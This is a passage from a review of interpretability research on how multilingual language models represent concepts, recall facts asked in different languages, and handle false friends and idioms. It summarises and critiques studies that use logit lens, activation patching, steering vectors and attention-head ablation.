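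The other cause is copying. Without patching, the model translated the French "tour" as the English "tour" instead of the expected "tower". Patching in the average replaced the activity for a word that looks English with activity for the concept, so the model wrote "tower". This answer is better, but the model may already have been able to translate the word.

Patching also made translations of the rarest words from French and Spanish less accurate. Many of the other errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt". So an averaged concept can carry much of a meaning without being precise enough to select the right word.

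In the last tenth of training, exact translations became more common while the share of synonyms stayed stable, which looked more like real improvement. The researchers attribute this to the training data, to which the developers had now added translations between many languages. Most earlier translations had involved English. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, so the added translations may not be the only cause.

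### Larger models and the shared space

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, studied finished models instead of checkpoints. They tested three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). The multiple-choice tests covered reading comprehension, world knowledge and common sense. They counted a model as consistent if it ranked the answer choices similarly in different languages.

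At every fourth layer, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the answer choices in the language of the question with their English translations:

language ratio = log (probability of the choices in the question's language ÷ probability of their English translations)

In the smaller models, the ratio was below zero in the middle layers, so the activity was closer to English. In the larger models, the activity moved towards the question's language earlier. In Gemma 2 27B, the ratio was above zero from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues interpret this shift as the activity leaving a shared space close to English and entering a separate space for each language.

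Languages with a higher ratio tended to have less consistent answers, but the strength of the correlation varied by model and test. For Qwen on the reading test, it was −0.4 in the smallest model, −0.2 in the middle one and 0.0 in the largest. On the common-sense test, it was −0.9 in all three. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models can store and retrieve more knowledge separately in each language, so moving out of the shared space does less harm.

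The ratio may partly reflect how the tokenizer splits words, though. When a word is split into many pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which can raise the word's average probability. *Copy First, Translate Later* used a similar calculation and warns of this bias. The bias could be strongest in languages with little training text, where models are also less accurate. In that case, the correlation could appear even if the models had no separate spaces.

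Steering tests this more directly. For each language, the researchers computed a steering vector from the English and original versions of 50 questions, then applied it while the model answered other questions. In Gemma 2 2B, steering towards English made the answers more accurate and more consistent with English, and steering in the opposite direction made them worse. Steering towards English worked best at two to three times the vector's original strength.

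The vector was the same for every question in a given language and test, so it could not supply the answers to individual questions. It may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or it may have corrected something simpler, such as a tendency to choose "A" too often in some languages. Steering towards English also differs somewhat from steering towards a shared space, even if that space lies closest to English.

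Steering helped larger models less. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it could make answers more consistent with those in English while lowering accuracy on the knowledge and common-sense tests. Greater agreement with English therefore does not reliably show that steering has improved access to the facts.

### Where the findings conflict

The main disagreement is over whether models learn separate concepts for each language before shared ones. Riemenschneider and Frank say they do, while the EuroLLM study found little evidence of this. Both could be right if the separate stage ended before the first EuroLLM checkpoint. But results from the nine-language model suggest a different early stage, in which the model mostly copies words and has not yet learned concepts that it could merge. Applying the EuroLLM patching test to that model's earliest checkpoints would help settle the question.

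Lim and colleagues' result does not contradict either study because it concerns a later stage. A model could merge its concepts during training and still move towards the question's language partway through computing each answer. Gemma 2 27B seems to do this. Its activity for the same questions in different languages was partly aligned from layers 14 to 26 and then separated. This shared stage was shorter than in the 9-billion-parameter model, where activity stayed mostly aligned from layers 18 to 38.

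The evidence on model size is less consistent. If limited capacity forces languages to share representations, larger models should keep languages more separate, as Lim and colleagues found. But the larger BLOOM model showed the same general trends as the smaller one, and making Blum and colleagues' models ten times larger or smaller made little difference. The large Gemma and Qwen models may also differ from the smaller ones in their training, so size may not explain the separation Lim and colleagues found.

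Models may also handle words and facts differently. The checkpoint studies tested concepts such as earthquakes and curtains, whereas Blum and colleagues and Oji and colleagues tested links between a subject and an answer. A model could represent Griffin and Portland the same way in every language and still connect them only when the question is in language A.

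## How does a model retrieve a fact asked in another language, and where do wrong answers arise?

When Llama 2 7B was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it answered Toronto. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, and the Chinese word for Toronto became the top prediction only near the final layer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a model can lose a correct answer while converting it into the output language.

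A model can give a wrong answer without any competition between answers, even when one seems to have won out over another. If it says Toronto is the capital of Canada, it may never have retrieved Ottawa, or it may have retrieved Ottawa and failed to put it into the language of the question. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when the subject (Canada), the relation (capital of), the output language and the answer each become available inside the model.

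### From the subject to the last position

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traced these steps in XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and Google's mT5 (3.7 billion). XGLM and EuroLLM process text from left to right, like the models behind chatbots. In mT5, one network processes the whole input and another generates the output. The researchers tested facts in English and ten other languages, using mPararel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences in 45 languages.

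The study included only facts that a model completed correctly. EuroLLM completed 2,332 in English and 1,790 in Arabic but only 42 in Japanese, so the study excluded Japanese for that model. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Oji and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer from shallow cues, such as a geographic association, without recalling the fact.

To find where in the model the subject affects the answer, Fierro and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens and then restored the original activations one part at a time. In EuroLLM and mT5, restoring the feedforward activations at the subject's last token did much to recover the answer, as it does in an English GPT-2 model. The location was similar in every language. XGLM did not show this effect, even in English.

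They then copied the activity at the last position of an English prompt into the last position of another prompt, one layer at a time. The table shows typical outputs for layers where the copied activity did not yet contain an answer of its own.

| Copied from | Copied into | Output | What the copied activity contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation |
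| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París", in Spanish | The relation but not the output language |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position receives the relation first, then the output language and finally the answer. Before the answer arrives, the activity at that position works like an instruction, such as "name the capital in English", that the model applies to whatever subject the text contains. An instruction from an English prompt works on a subject in a Spanish text, so the model's representations of the subject and the relation must be largely independent of language. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived in about the same layers, and the researchers could not separate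 them.

In recall, only the relation comes before the output language. The answer comes after it, as the concept did when Dumas and colleagues studied translation. The two results are therefore more alike than Fierro and colleagues suggest by contrasting them.

All the copied activity came from English prompts. The experiments therefore show that an English instruction can work in prompts in other languages, but not whether a Japanese instruction would work equally well in an English prompt. For some languages, the English instruction raised the probability of the right answer above its normal level. Fierro and colleagues conclude that editing a stored fact may require changing late feedforward networks as well as early ones, but they propose no repair for failed recall.

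A model can represent a subject independently of language only if it recognises the subject's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested whether models could translate the subjects and answers of facts in 17 languages. Models rarely recalled a fact consistently in two languages unless they could match either the subject or the answer between them. This suggests that some failures begin when the model tries to recognise the subject, before it retrieves an answer. The evidence is a correlation, though, and obscure subjects may have both names that are hard to translate and facts that are hard to recall.

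### Recall in English, then translation

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, studied wrong answers as well as right ones. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 28 layers, unfinished sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is". The test covered 477 facts about ten relations, including currencies and musicians' instruments, in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish).

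The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English questions correctly. In these cases, the logit lens showed much the same sequence as in Wendler and colleagues' translation tests. The English answer began to rise around layer 10 and, on average, ranked first at layer 21. The answer in the language of the question overtook it only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the fact through the mechanisms it uses for English and then translates the result.

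This path can fail in two places. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English word ranked first at layer 21, but the model did not produce its translation. In the other 78.3%, the correct English word did not rank first at that layer, so the translation step did not have the correct word to translate.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of layer. Translation would account for 12% of the errors if the researchers used layer 20 and 51% if they used layer 26. The 51% may be too high because they accepted any token that formed part of the English answer. It may also include cases where the model was about to give the right answer in English, which the test would count as wrong. Even so, the right answer may have been available at some point in many more than 21.7% of the errors.

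The proposed path doesn't cover every correct answer either. For 123 of the 508 correct answers, the English word did not rank first at layer 21. The model may have reached these answers by another route, or the lens may have missed the English stage.

Better evidence comes from attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention step and move different information between positions. For each relation, Lu and colleagues found the five heads that mattered most for correct English answers and disabled them while the model answered in other languages. Accuracy fell considerably on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, disabling the heads had little or no effect on the model's scores for the right answer or for the wrong answer it had given. The heads that should have retrieved the right answer were contributing almost nothing, so in most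 of these failures the right answer probably did not lose to a stronger competing answer.

### Two vectors, two repairs

Lu and colleagues designed a separate repair for each failure. For the translation step, they used the fact that the model could translate 56.1% of the answers when directly asked to, for example with "Please translate this word into Spanish". They computed

translation vector = average activity for translation prompts − average activity for recall prompts

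and added it at the last position at layer 21. When the correct English word ranked first at that layer, the model now produced the right final answer 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%, averaged over the five languages.

For the recall step, they put five solved examples in front of each question, averaged the activity at the last position over all relations and languages, and added this average at layer 3 when the model answered without examples. The resulting accuracies on test questions were as follows:

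| Language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The two vectors were not specific to any question, relation or language, so they could not supply the answers. The model must already have contained many of the facts it was failing to produce.

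It is less certain what the vectors repaired. The recall vector also raised English accuracy by 11 points, which suggests that it partly works by indicating the type of task. Lu and colleagues noticed that the top word in a late layer was sometimes nonsense, such as "WHAT", but became a sensible answer, such as "mammals", when they added the translation vector. Putting the five solved examples directly in the prompt worked better than the vectors. An ordinary model with 3 billion parameters gets only 2.4% of these easy questions right in Chinese, which may simply be because it doesn't give its answer as the next word.

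The translation results for Chinese also suggest that the model can find the right answer but fail to express it in Chinese. When the correct English word ranked first at layer 21, the model never produced the right Chinese answer before the intervention, but did so 67% of the time afterwards. If competing concepts had caused the errors, a different one would have had to override the right answer on every question, and a single general vector would have had to counteract most of them. A missing signal to answer in Chinese is a simpler explanation.

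The vectors worked better than having the model translate each question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, because errors built up over those steps. In one case, a Chinese question about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* became an English question about the cathedral, and the model answered Latin. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task, was more accurate overall than the vectors.

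### How Toronto overtakes Ottawa

Wang and colleagues studied questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They built the KLAR dataset, with 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 20 relations, and tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. Each prompt was a question followed by "The answer is:" in the same language.

They judged the whole answer instead of only its first token. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered South America instead of Antarctica. The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token, so a test of the first token alone would have counted the answer as correct.

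To find the stages of recall, Wang and colleagues compared a model's activity for questions in different languages. Up to about layer 9, activity was similar even for questions about different relations. After that, it differed by relation, but activity for "the capital of Canada" in one language still resembled activity for "the capital of Spain" in another. Activity for questions with different answers began to diverge at layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. Activity for the same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM, where the researchers think the models switch to the output language.

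When a model answered incorrectly, the pattern was the same at first. On average, the correct answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers, both in English and in the language of the question. In the last layers, a wrong answer in the language of the question overtook it. This happened in the Ottawa and Toronto example, in Spanish with the capital of the Netherlands, and in Chinese with the capital of West Germany.

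This is the clearest case here of a wrong answer overtaking the right one, although the wrong answer was another city, not another language's concept of a capital. It is unclear when the wrong answer emerged, because Wang and colleagues tracked the right answer in both languages but the wrong one only in the language of the question. "Toronto" may already have been close behind "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, in which case the last layers only reversed a small difference. If it was far behind, the move to Chinese must have introduced the error. Tracking the English word "Toronto" in the same run would distinguish these cases. Even then, a change in ranking would not show that "Toronto" suppressed "Ottawa".

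Their repair skips the last layers. For each language, they estimated

final activity = β × W × activity at layer n + b

where W is the average effect of a small change at layer n on the final layer, much like the averages behind the J-lens. They calculated W and b from 25 correctly answered questions per relation, and chose the strength β separately for each language. The shortcut started from layer 30 in Llama 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM.

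| | Llama 2 7B, original | With shortcut | BLOOM-560M, original | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 71.5% | 76.1% | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| Consistency between languages | 70.4% | 75.5% | 54.2% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy in English | 81.4% | 85.1% | 46.8% | 58.2% |
| Accuracy in Chinese | 53.9% | 61.4% | 35.5% | 43.9% |

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on the full dataset, including the questions they had used to calculate it. The model already answered those questions correctly, so the overlap cannot explain the higher accuracy.

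The results for English are a problem for their explanation, because a shortcut that worked by avoiding errors in translating out of English should have done little for English questions. In Llama 2, Chinese and Japanese gained about twice as much as English, as the explanation predicts, but in BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. The last layers may therefore introduce errors unrelated to translation, and averaging over correct answers may remove some of these too.

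### Why the studies put the errors in different places

Lu and colleagues found that most errors began before the translation step, while Wang and colleagues identified the late language step as the main point of failure. Much of the difference comes from the questions they examined. Wang and colleagues selected facts the model knew in English, which excluded those it did not know at all. Lu and colleagues included every wrong answer, and their model missed 39% of the test questions even in English.

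The prompts differed too. "The answer is:" calls for an answer, whereas an unfinished sentence can continue in many ways. Llama 2 got 53.9% right in Chinese with "The answer is:" and Llama 3.2 got 2.4% with unfinished sentences, though the models and facts also differed. Wang and colleagues also report average rankings and individual examples, not the share of errors that arose late, so the two results are not directly comparable. Running both analyses on the same model, facts and prompts would resolve much of this uncertainty.

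Changing only the prompt can help to distinguish a failure to recall a fact from a failure to express it. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asks models about Nigerian facts in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. In one condition, it keeps the question the same and changes one word of the instruction so that the model has to answer in English. If the model then answers correctly, it was able to retrieve the fact from the original question. But asking for English might also help the model retrieve the fact, so an improvement would not prove that expression was the only problem.

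### Is the middle English or language-neutral?

All three studies find a language-dependent step late in recall, but they differ on what comes before it. Fierro and colleagues describe the subject and the relation as largely language-independent. Lu and colleagues describe recall as English-centred. Wang and colleagues argue that models work in a concept space of their own, which leans towards English in some models.

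They also seem to disagree about whether the model settles on the answer or its language first. Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe a model that finds the answer first and then puts it into the right language. If so, copying activity from "France's capital is" into the Spanish question about Germany's capital should have produced "París", the copied answer in Spanish, at some layers. Fierro and colleagues rarely saw this.

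The two orders are compatible if the instruction to use a language is present before the model retrieves the answer but takes effect afterwards, as seems to happen in translation. Activity copied from an English prompt would then carry both Paris and the instruction to write English, so the output would be "Paris". To test this, researchers could replace only the language signal after "Ottawa" appears in the middle layers. If the model wrote the city's name in the new language, the conversion into that language would have to happen after the model retrieves the answer.

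Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Wang and colleagues identified the language of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, the same layers showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages, which was similar whatever language the question was in. The exact proportions are unreliable because a single token is often too short to identify its language. But the contrast suggests that the training text determines how much English dominates the middle layers. Lu and colleagues tested only a Llama model.

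Their test of attention heads does not show whether the mechanism is shared across languages or centred on English. They selected heads that were important in English and showed that other languages need them too, but heads that serve every language equally would give the same result. It would be more informative to run the test in reverse, selecting heads with Korean questions and measuring how much they matter in English. If they matter as much there as the English-selected heads do in Korean, the mechanism is shared. If the effect is much stronger in one direction, the mechanism is centred on English. Fierro and colleagues' experiment could be reversed in the same way, by copying activity from Korean prompts into English and Japanese ones.

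Another test could use English words with two meanings. One relation in Lu and colleagues' dataset is the instrument a musician plays, and "organ" can mean an instrument or a body part. Japanese has separate words for these. If recall passes through the English word, a model should sometimes give the Japanese word for the body part. That mistake should be very rare if recall passes through the concept of the instrument.

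Models can also use English as an intermediate step in the text they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that they often translated a task into English and planned in English before answering. Removing their translation tool made their behaviour less consistent across languages once the researchers controlled for length, and the effect was larger in models that used the tool more. Google's Gemma followed an instruction to reason in the language of the task in only 0.79% of runs with tasks in non-Latin scripts. Writing in English may help a model, but it is not evidence that the model's internal representations are English.

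### Predicting failure from overlapping directions

A model might also fail to give the right answer because the direction for the fact overlaps with those for the language. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had earlier worked on *Paths Not Taken*, tested whether this overlap can predict which facts a model will get wrong before anyone asks about them.

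For each KLAR fact, they took the model's activity for the English question and subtracted the average for similar questions. They represented each language by a set of perpendicular directions that captured most of the variation in ordinary text in that language. In this case, their measure reduces to

interference = sum of |cosine between the fact and each language direction| ÷ (number of language directions + 1)

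Suppose a language has two directions. A fact with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 has an interference of 0.3, and a fact with cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 has an interference of 0.1. The first fact should be harder to recall in that language. The calculation uses only the English question and general text in the other language, so it doesn't require translating the question.

The researchers considered only facts that the model could recall in English. They ranked these facts by interference and measured how well the ranking put failures ahead of successes. A random ranking would get a score equal to the share of failures.

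| Model and language | Score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Dutch | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Korean | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B, Japanese | 0.412 | 0.398 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, Japanese | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, Chinese | 0.226 | 0.237 |

The ranking beat chance in all ten languages for Llama 3.2 and in 18 of 20 cases for the two other models. The exceptions were Japanese in Llama 2, where the small improvement could be due to chance, and Chinese in Qwen, where the ranking did slightly worse than a random one.

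*Adversarial Concept Search* suggests that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese, which would make the overlap between an English fact and the Chinese language irrelevant. We would expect this exception if Qwen had learned separate Chinese versions of those facts. A low failure rate does not explain the Chinese result, since Qwen failed even less often in French, where the ranking worked. Direct retrieval is a less convincing explanation for Japanese in Llama 2, which was trained on very little text in any language but English. The researchers did not examine how either model retrieved the facts, so both explanations are guesses.

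Even where the method works, the correlation between interference and correct answers is often weak. In Llama 3.2, it ranged from −0.29 in Dutch to −0.08 in Chinese. The correlation could also arise because rare facts have both more overlap and more errors. In a separate experiment with small models and artificial commands, interference usually predicted errors better than word frequency in the training data did, but the researchers could not make this comparison for real facts. They also did not test whether changing the overlap improved recall.

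If overlap does cause errors, it could do so without a rival answer. The language directions could blur the fact so much that the model never forms the right answer and could output any plausible word instead. The ranking predicts that the model will fail but not which wrong answer it will give. Checking whether facts with high interference lack the English answer at layer 21 would connect these results to the earlier failure in *Paths Not Taken*.

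### Questions that take two steps

To answer "What is the capital of Rod Laver's nationality?", a model must identify the tennis player as Australian and then name Canberra. A model can answer each step correctly in Korean and still get the combined question wrong. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the intermediate result (here, Australia) into the final answer. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately in that language.

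They scored each of a model's 5,120 heads by its importance in three tasks:

score = importance for the first step + importance for the whole question − importance for the second step alone

A head that carries "Australia" forward should matter when the model has to work out the country, but not when the question supplies it. The researchers first selected heads that scored highly in all five languages, then selected from the remaining heads those that scored highly in each non-English language. They then tested whether these heads affected the answer. This left Llama with 70 shared heads and 8 to 31 for each non-English language, and Qwen with 42 shared heads and 28 to 87 for each.

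The sets of heads for different languages overlap little, as Kim and colleagues emphasise, but more than chance would predict. The heads that two languages shared made up, on average, 1.7% of their combined heads in Llama and 5.7% in Qwen, whereas two random sets of this size would overlap by less than 1%. These figures exclude the heads common to all five languages, which the method had already removed.

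Disabling the shared heads typically reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 2 to 8, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it by a factor of no more than about 1.05. Disabling a language's own heads reduced it by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5. Shared and language-specific heads therefore both contribute to correct answers, and the shared heads usually contribute more.

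The models answered some questions correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Doubling the output of the shared heads corrected 37–52% of these wrong answers in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, depending on the language. Doubling random heads corrected an average of 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. Doubling a language's own heads corrected 5–17% of all wrong answers in that language.

The models could therefore have produced many of the right answers, but Kim and colleagues did not establish why the models had missed them. They first proposed that the shared heads contribute too weakly when a model fails, but the strength of the heads' output differed by no more than about 1% between successes and failures. The heads' output may instead have pointed in the wrong direction, such as the direction for a different country, or a rival answer may have scored higher for other reasons. In the second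 case, doubling the heads' output could raise the right answer's score above the rival's without correcting the cause of the error.

The prompts kept the subject's name in English in every language, so "Rod Laver" appeared in Latin letters in a Korean question. This removed most of the difficulty of recognising the subject, although Kim and colleagues report similar results with translated names. To find out why the model failed on some questions, they suggest comparing the direction of the heads' output in successes and failures, and checking whether "Australia" is still present when the answer is wrong.

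## Can several readings of the same words be active at once?

The word "room" means cream in Dutch. Linguists call words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning interlingual homographs, or false friends. They are useful for studying competition because the same letters could activate two readings, one from each language.

When bilingual people read a false friend, a word that has different meanings in their two languages, both meanings seem to become active at least some of the time. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) describes an experiment by Elston-Güttler and colleagues in which German speakers read English sentences that ended in a false friend. They then decided whether another string of letters was a real word. They were much slower when that word was related to the false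 friend's German meaning, and watching a film in German beforehand increased the interference.

### Four pronunciations compete

Multilink is a computer model of how bilinguals recognise and translate words. Unlike a language model, it does not learn from text. Researchers give it a separate node for each spelling, pronunciation and meaning, and set the connection strengths themselves. *Reducing Noise from Competing Neighbours* (Van Geffen, 2020) shows that the input "room" activates both the Dutch and English spellings, which activate the meanings CREAM and ROOM. Each meaning then activates its pronunciation in both languages, so four pronunciations compete: Dutch "room" and "kamer", and English "cream" and "room".

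The original version output the first pronunciation to pass a threshold of 0.72. When the task was to translate the Dutch "room" into English, all four pronunciations passed, and the first was the English "room" instead of "cream". Van Geffen added lateral inhibition, in which active nodes weaken others of the same type, but this did not solve the problem. Strong inhibition also eliminates correct translations before they can become active. Checking each candidate's language and then its meaning solved the problem.

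In Multilink, several readings can be active at once, and suppression alone does not select the right one. This is easy to see because the researchers who built it assigned a meaning to every node. In a language model, researchers have to find the two meanings before they can test whether one weakens the other.

### How language models handle false friends

Tanwar and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, on false friends between English and Spanish, French or German. They compared these with cognates, which share both spelling and meaning (such as "blind" in English and German), and with ordinary translations, which share only the meaning. In the first task, the models saw eight solved examples and then had to decide whether two words had the same meaning. The table shows how often four of them were right:

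| | Cognates | Ordinary translations | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.0% |

BLOOMZ did well on false friends only because it called almost every pair different. The fifth model, Llama 2 7B, got 55.1% of false friends right, a little better than guessing. The hardest pairs were those with identical spelling, such as "gift", which means poison in German. Llama 3.1 got none of these pairs right in Spanish, 3% in German and 6% in French.

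These errors could mean that two meanings competed and the wrong one won, but a model that treats similar spelling as a sign of similar meaning would make the same errors. The prompt also named the two languages only once, before the examples, so to judge "gift" and "gift", a model had to infer that one was English and the other German.

The second task is a better test of rival meanings. The models chose between two definitions of a word, such as "pregnant" and "embarrassed" for the Spanish "embarazada". For false friends, the wrong option was the meaning of the similar word in the other language, while for cognates it was an unrelated meaning. If the rival meaning were strongly active, false friends should have been much harder than cognates, but in Spanish Llama 3.1 got 72.3% of false friends and 73.5% of cognates right. The gap was larger in French, at 69.6% for false friends and 77.0%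 for cognates.

The scores are suspiciously low overall, though. Llama 3.1 chose the right definition for only 57% of English cognates, and Llama 2 did so for 18%. Guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so Llama 2 probably had trouble with the format of the task.

In the third task, Tanwar and colleagues put a word from one language into a sentence written for its false friend in another. One sentence began "The 'balón' floated gently into the sky", using the Spanish word for a ball where the context calls for "balloon". They tested only Llama 3.1, and linguists classified its answers. In English sentences, the model gave the foreign word the English meaning 60–69% of the time, as the context required. In French, German and Spanish sentences, where the context favoured the non-English meaning, it still gave the English word its English meaning 62% of the time.

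English therefore had an advantage in both directions. This pattern could arise because the model is English-centred or because it knows English words better. Even when Llama 3.1 labelled a word as Spanish, French or German, it gave the word its English meaning 55% of the time.

*Thank You, Stingray* (2024) also found that most models could not distinguish the meanings of false friends. False friends between Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, were harder than those between Indonesian and Tagalog. But all of these tests require the model to give one answer, so they can't show whether it represented both meanings before answering.

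### The same letters or the same meaning?

Looking inside the model creates another difficulty, because two readings of one word begin with the same letters. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters for English words such as "bank". They compared the activity of neurons in sentences with the same word and different meanings ("river bank" and a bank that lends money) and in sentences with different words and the same meaning. They then calculated

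word-form ratio = (overlap for same word, different meaning − overlap for different word, same meaning) ÷ (overlap for same word, same meaning − overlap for different word, different meaning)

A ratio above zero means sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. The ratio was above zero in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The ratio fell with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29 in GPT-2, so the effect of word form weakens in later layers but does not disappear.

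Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features, do not always separate a word's meanings. In two smaller models, 18–36% of the features active for ambiguous words responded about equally to both meanings. A feature that is active for "gift" in both English and German, where the word means "poison", may be responding to the letters, in which case it would not be evidence that the model represents a present and a poison at the same time.

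In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect across languages. They trained 24 small models on English and one other language and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. In one condition, the languages shared only the tokens whose meanings differed most. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, these tokens ended up more similar to their English counterparts than tokens with matching meanings did. Sharing a vocabulary entry was enough to make the models represent unrelated meanings similarly. When the languages shared all their common tokens, those with matching meanings were more similar, as expected.

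Sharing tokens with different meanings did not do much harm. The English–Spanish models, trained on a reasoning task in English and then tested in Spanish, scored 74.6% when the two languages shared only the tokens whose meanings differed most, and 42.7% when they shared none. Any interference between meanings must have been small compared with the benefit of sharing.

Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, come closer to testing that interference. They trained small Dutch–English models on about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch. In some models, a false friend had a single vocabulary entry for both languages, and in others it had one for each. The researchers then measured

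surprisal = −log₂ p(word given the preceding text)

A word's surprisal rises as the word gets harder to predict, from 2 bits at a probability of 1/4 to 3 bits at 1/8. Researchers compared false friends such as "brand" (fire) with purely Dutch words such as "kogel" (bullet) in Dutch sentences. If the English meaning interfered, "brand" should have been harder to predict. When the two languages shared one entry for a false friend, it was easier to predict than the Dutch words, mainly because false friends appeared more often in the training data across the two languages. When each language had its own entry, the languages had little effect on each other.

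This is evidence against a large penalty from sharing, but not against both meanings being active at once. Surprisal depends only on the text before the word, so it measures the probability the model assigns to "brand", not what the model represents after processing it.

### Why a flipped answer does not prove suppression

Changing a concept inside the model can reveal more than measuring overlap, but the result is easy to misread. Take the ambulance question again, with a score of 3 for 119 and 2 for 911. A researcher weakens the concept of Japan, which lowers the score of 119 by 2. The table shows two possible results:

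| | Score of 119 | Score of 911 | Probability of 119 | Probability of 911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| After, if Japan was not suppressing the rival | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| After, if Japan was suppressing the rival | 1 | 2.5 | 18% | 82% |

Weakening Japan flips the answer from 119 to 911 with or without suppression. Without suppression, the score of 911 doesn't change, but its probability rises by 46 percentage points because it was already in second place. With suppression, the score of 911 also rises. The answer is the same in both cases and the probabilities are not very different, so researchers have to examine the score of 911 to detect suppression.

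Scores also need a reference point, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. If an intervention raises the scores of 911 and of unrelated words such as "lemon" by the same 0.5, it has not released 911 in particular. Similarly, swapping unspoken concepts can redirect an answer without showing that the two concepts affect each other.

### Two routes for an idiom

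The most detailed evidence on two readings of the same words comes from English alone. "He would kick the bucket because he was so" could continue with "old" if he is dying, or with "angry" if he is kicking a container. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 245 such idioms, mainly on Llama 3.2 1B. For each idiom, it added up the probabilities of 20 words that fit the figurative reading and, separately, of 20 that fit the literal one.

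Oh and colleagues disabled individual steps of the model at the idiom by replacing each step's output with its average over all the idiom sentences. Disabling steps in the early layers had the largest effect. When they disabled the attention step in layer 1, the probability of the figurative words fell by 0.30 and that of the literal words rose by 0.16. They conclude that the early layers retrieve the figurative reading and suppress the literal one.

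The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is not. When the figurative words lose probability, other words must gain it, and the literal ones could gain 0.16 of it without any change in their scores.

A second experiment did the reverse, copying activity from the idiom into a sentence about kicking a container. The researchers copied only the early feedforward steps and the attention heads that mattered most for idioms. Figurative words gained 0.17 and literal words lost 0.29, while copying activity from random parts of the model had almost no effect. This time the literal words lost more than the figurative ones gained, so a rise in the figurative scores cannot be the whole explanation. But copying also overwrote some of the activity for the container, so the literal reading may have weakened because the researchers removed part of it, not because the figurative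 reading suppressed it.

The two readings also seem to reach the end of the sentence by different routes. From about layer 4, the model's activity at "because" resembled the figurative meaning more than the literal one. Oh and colleagues found that a route through this word favours the figurative reading, while a direct route from the idiom to the final prediction favours the literal one. Both readings therefore remain available after the model starts to favour one. If an earlier sentence supports the literal reading, the early layers retrieve less of the figurative one, and later attention steps adjust the interpretation further.

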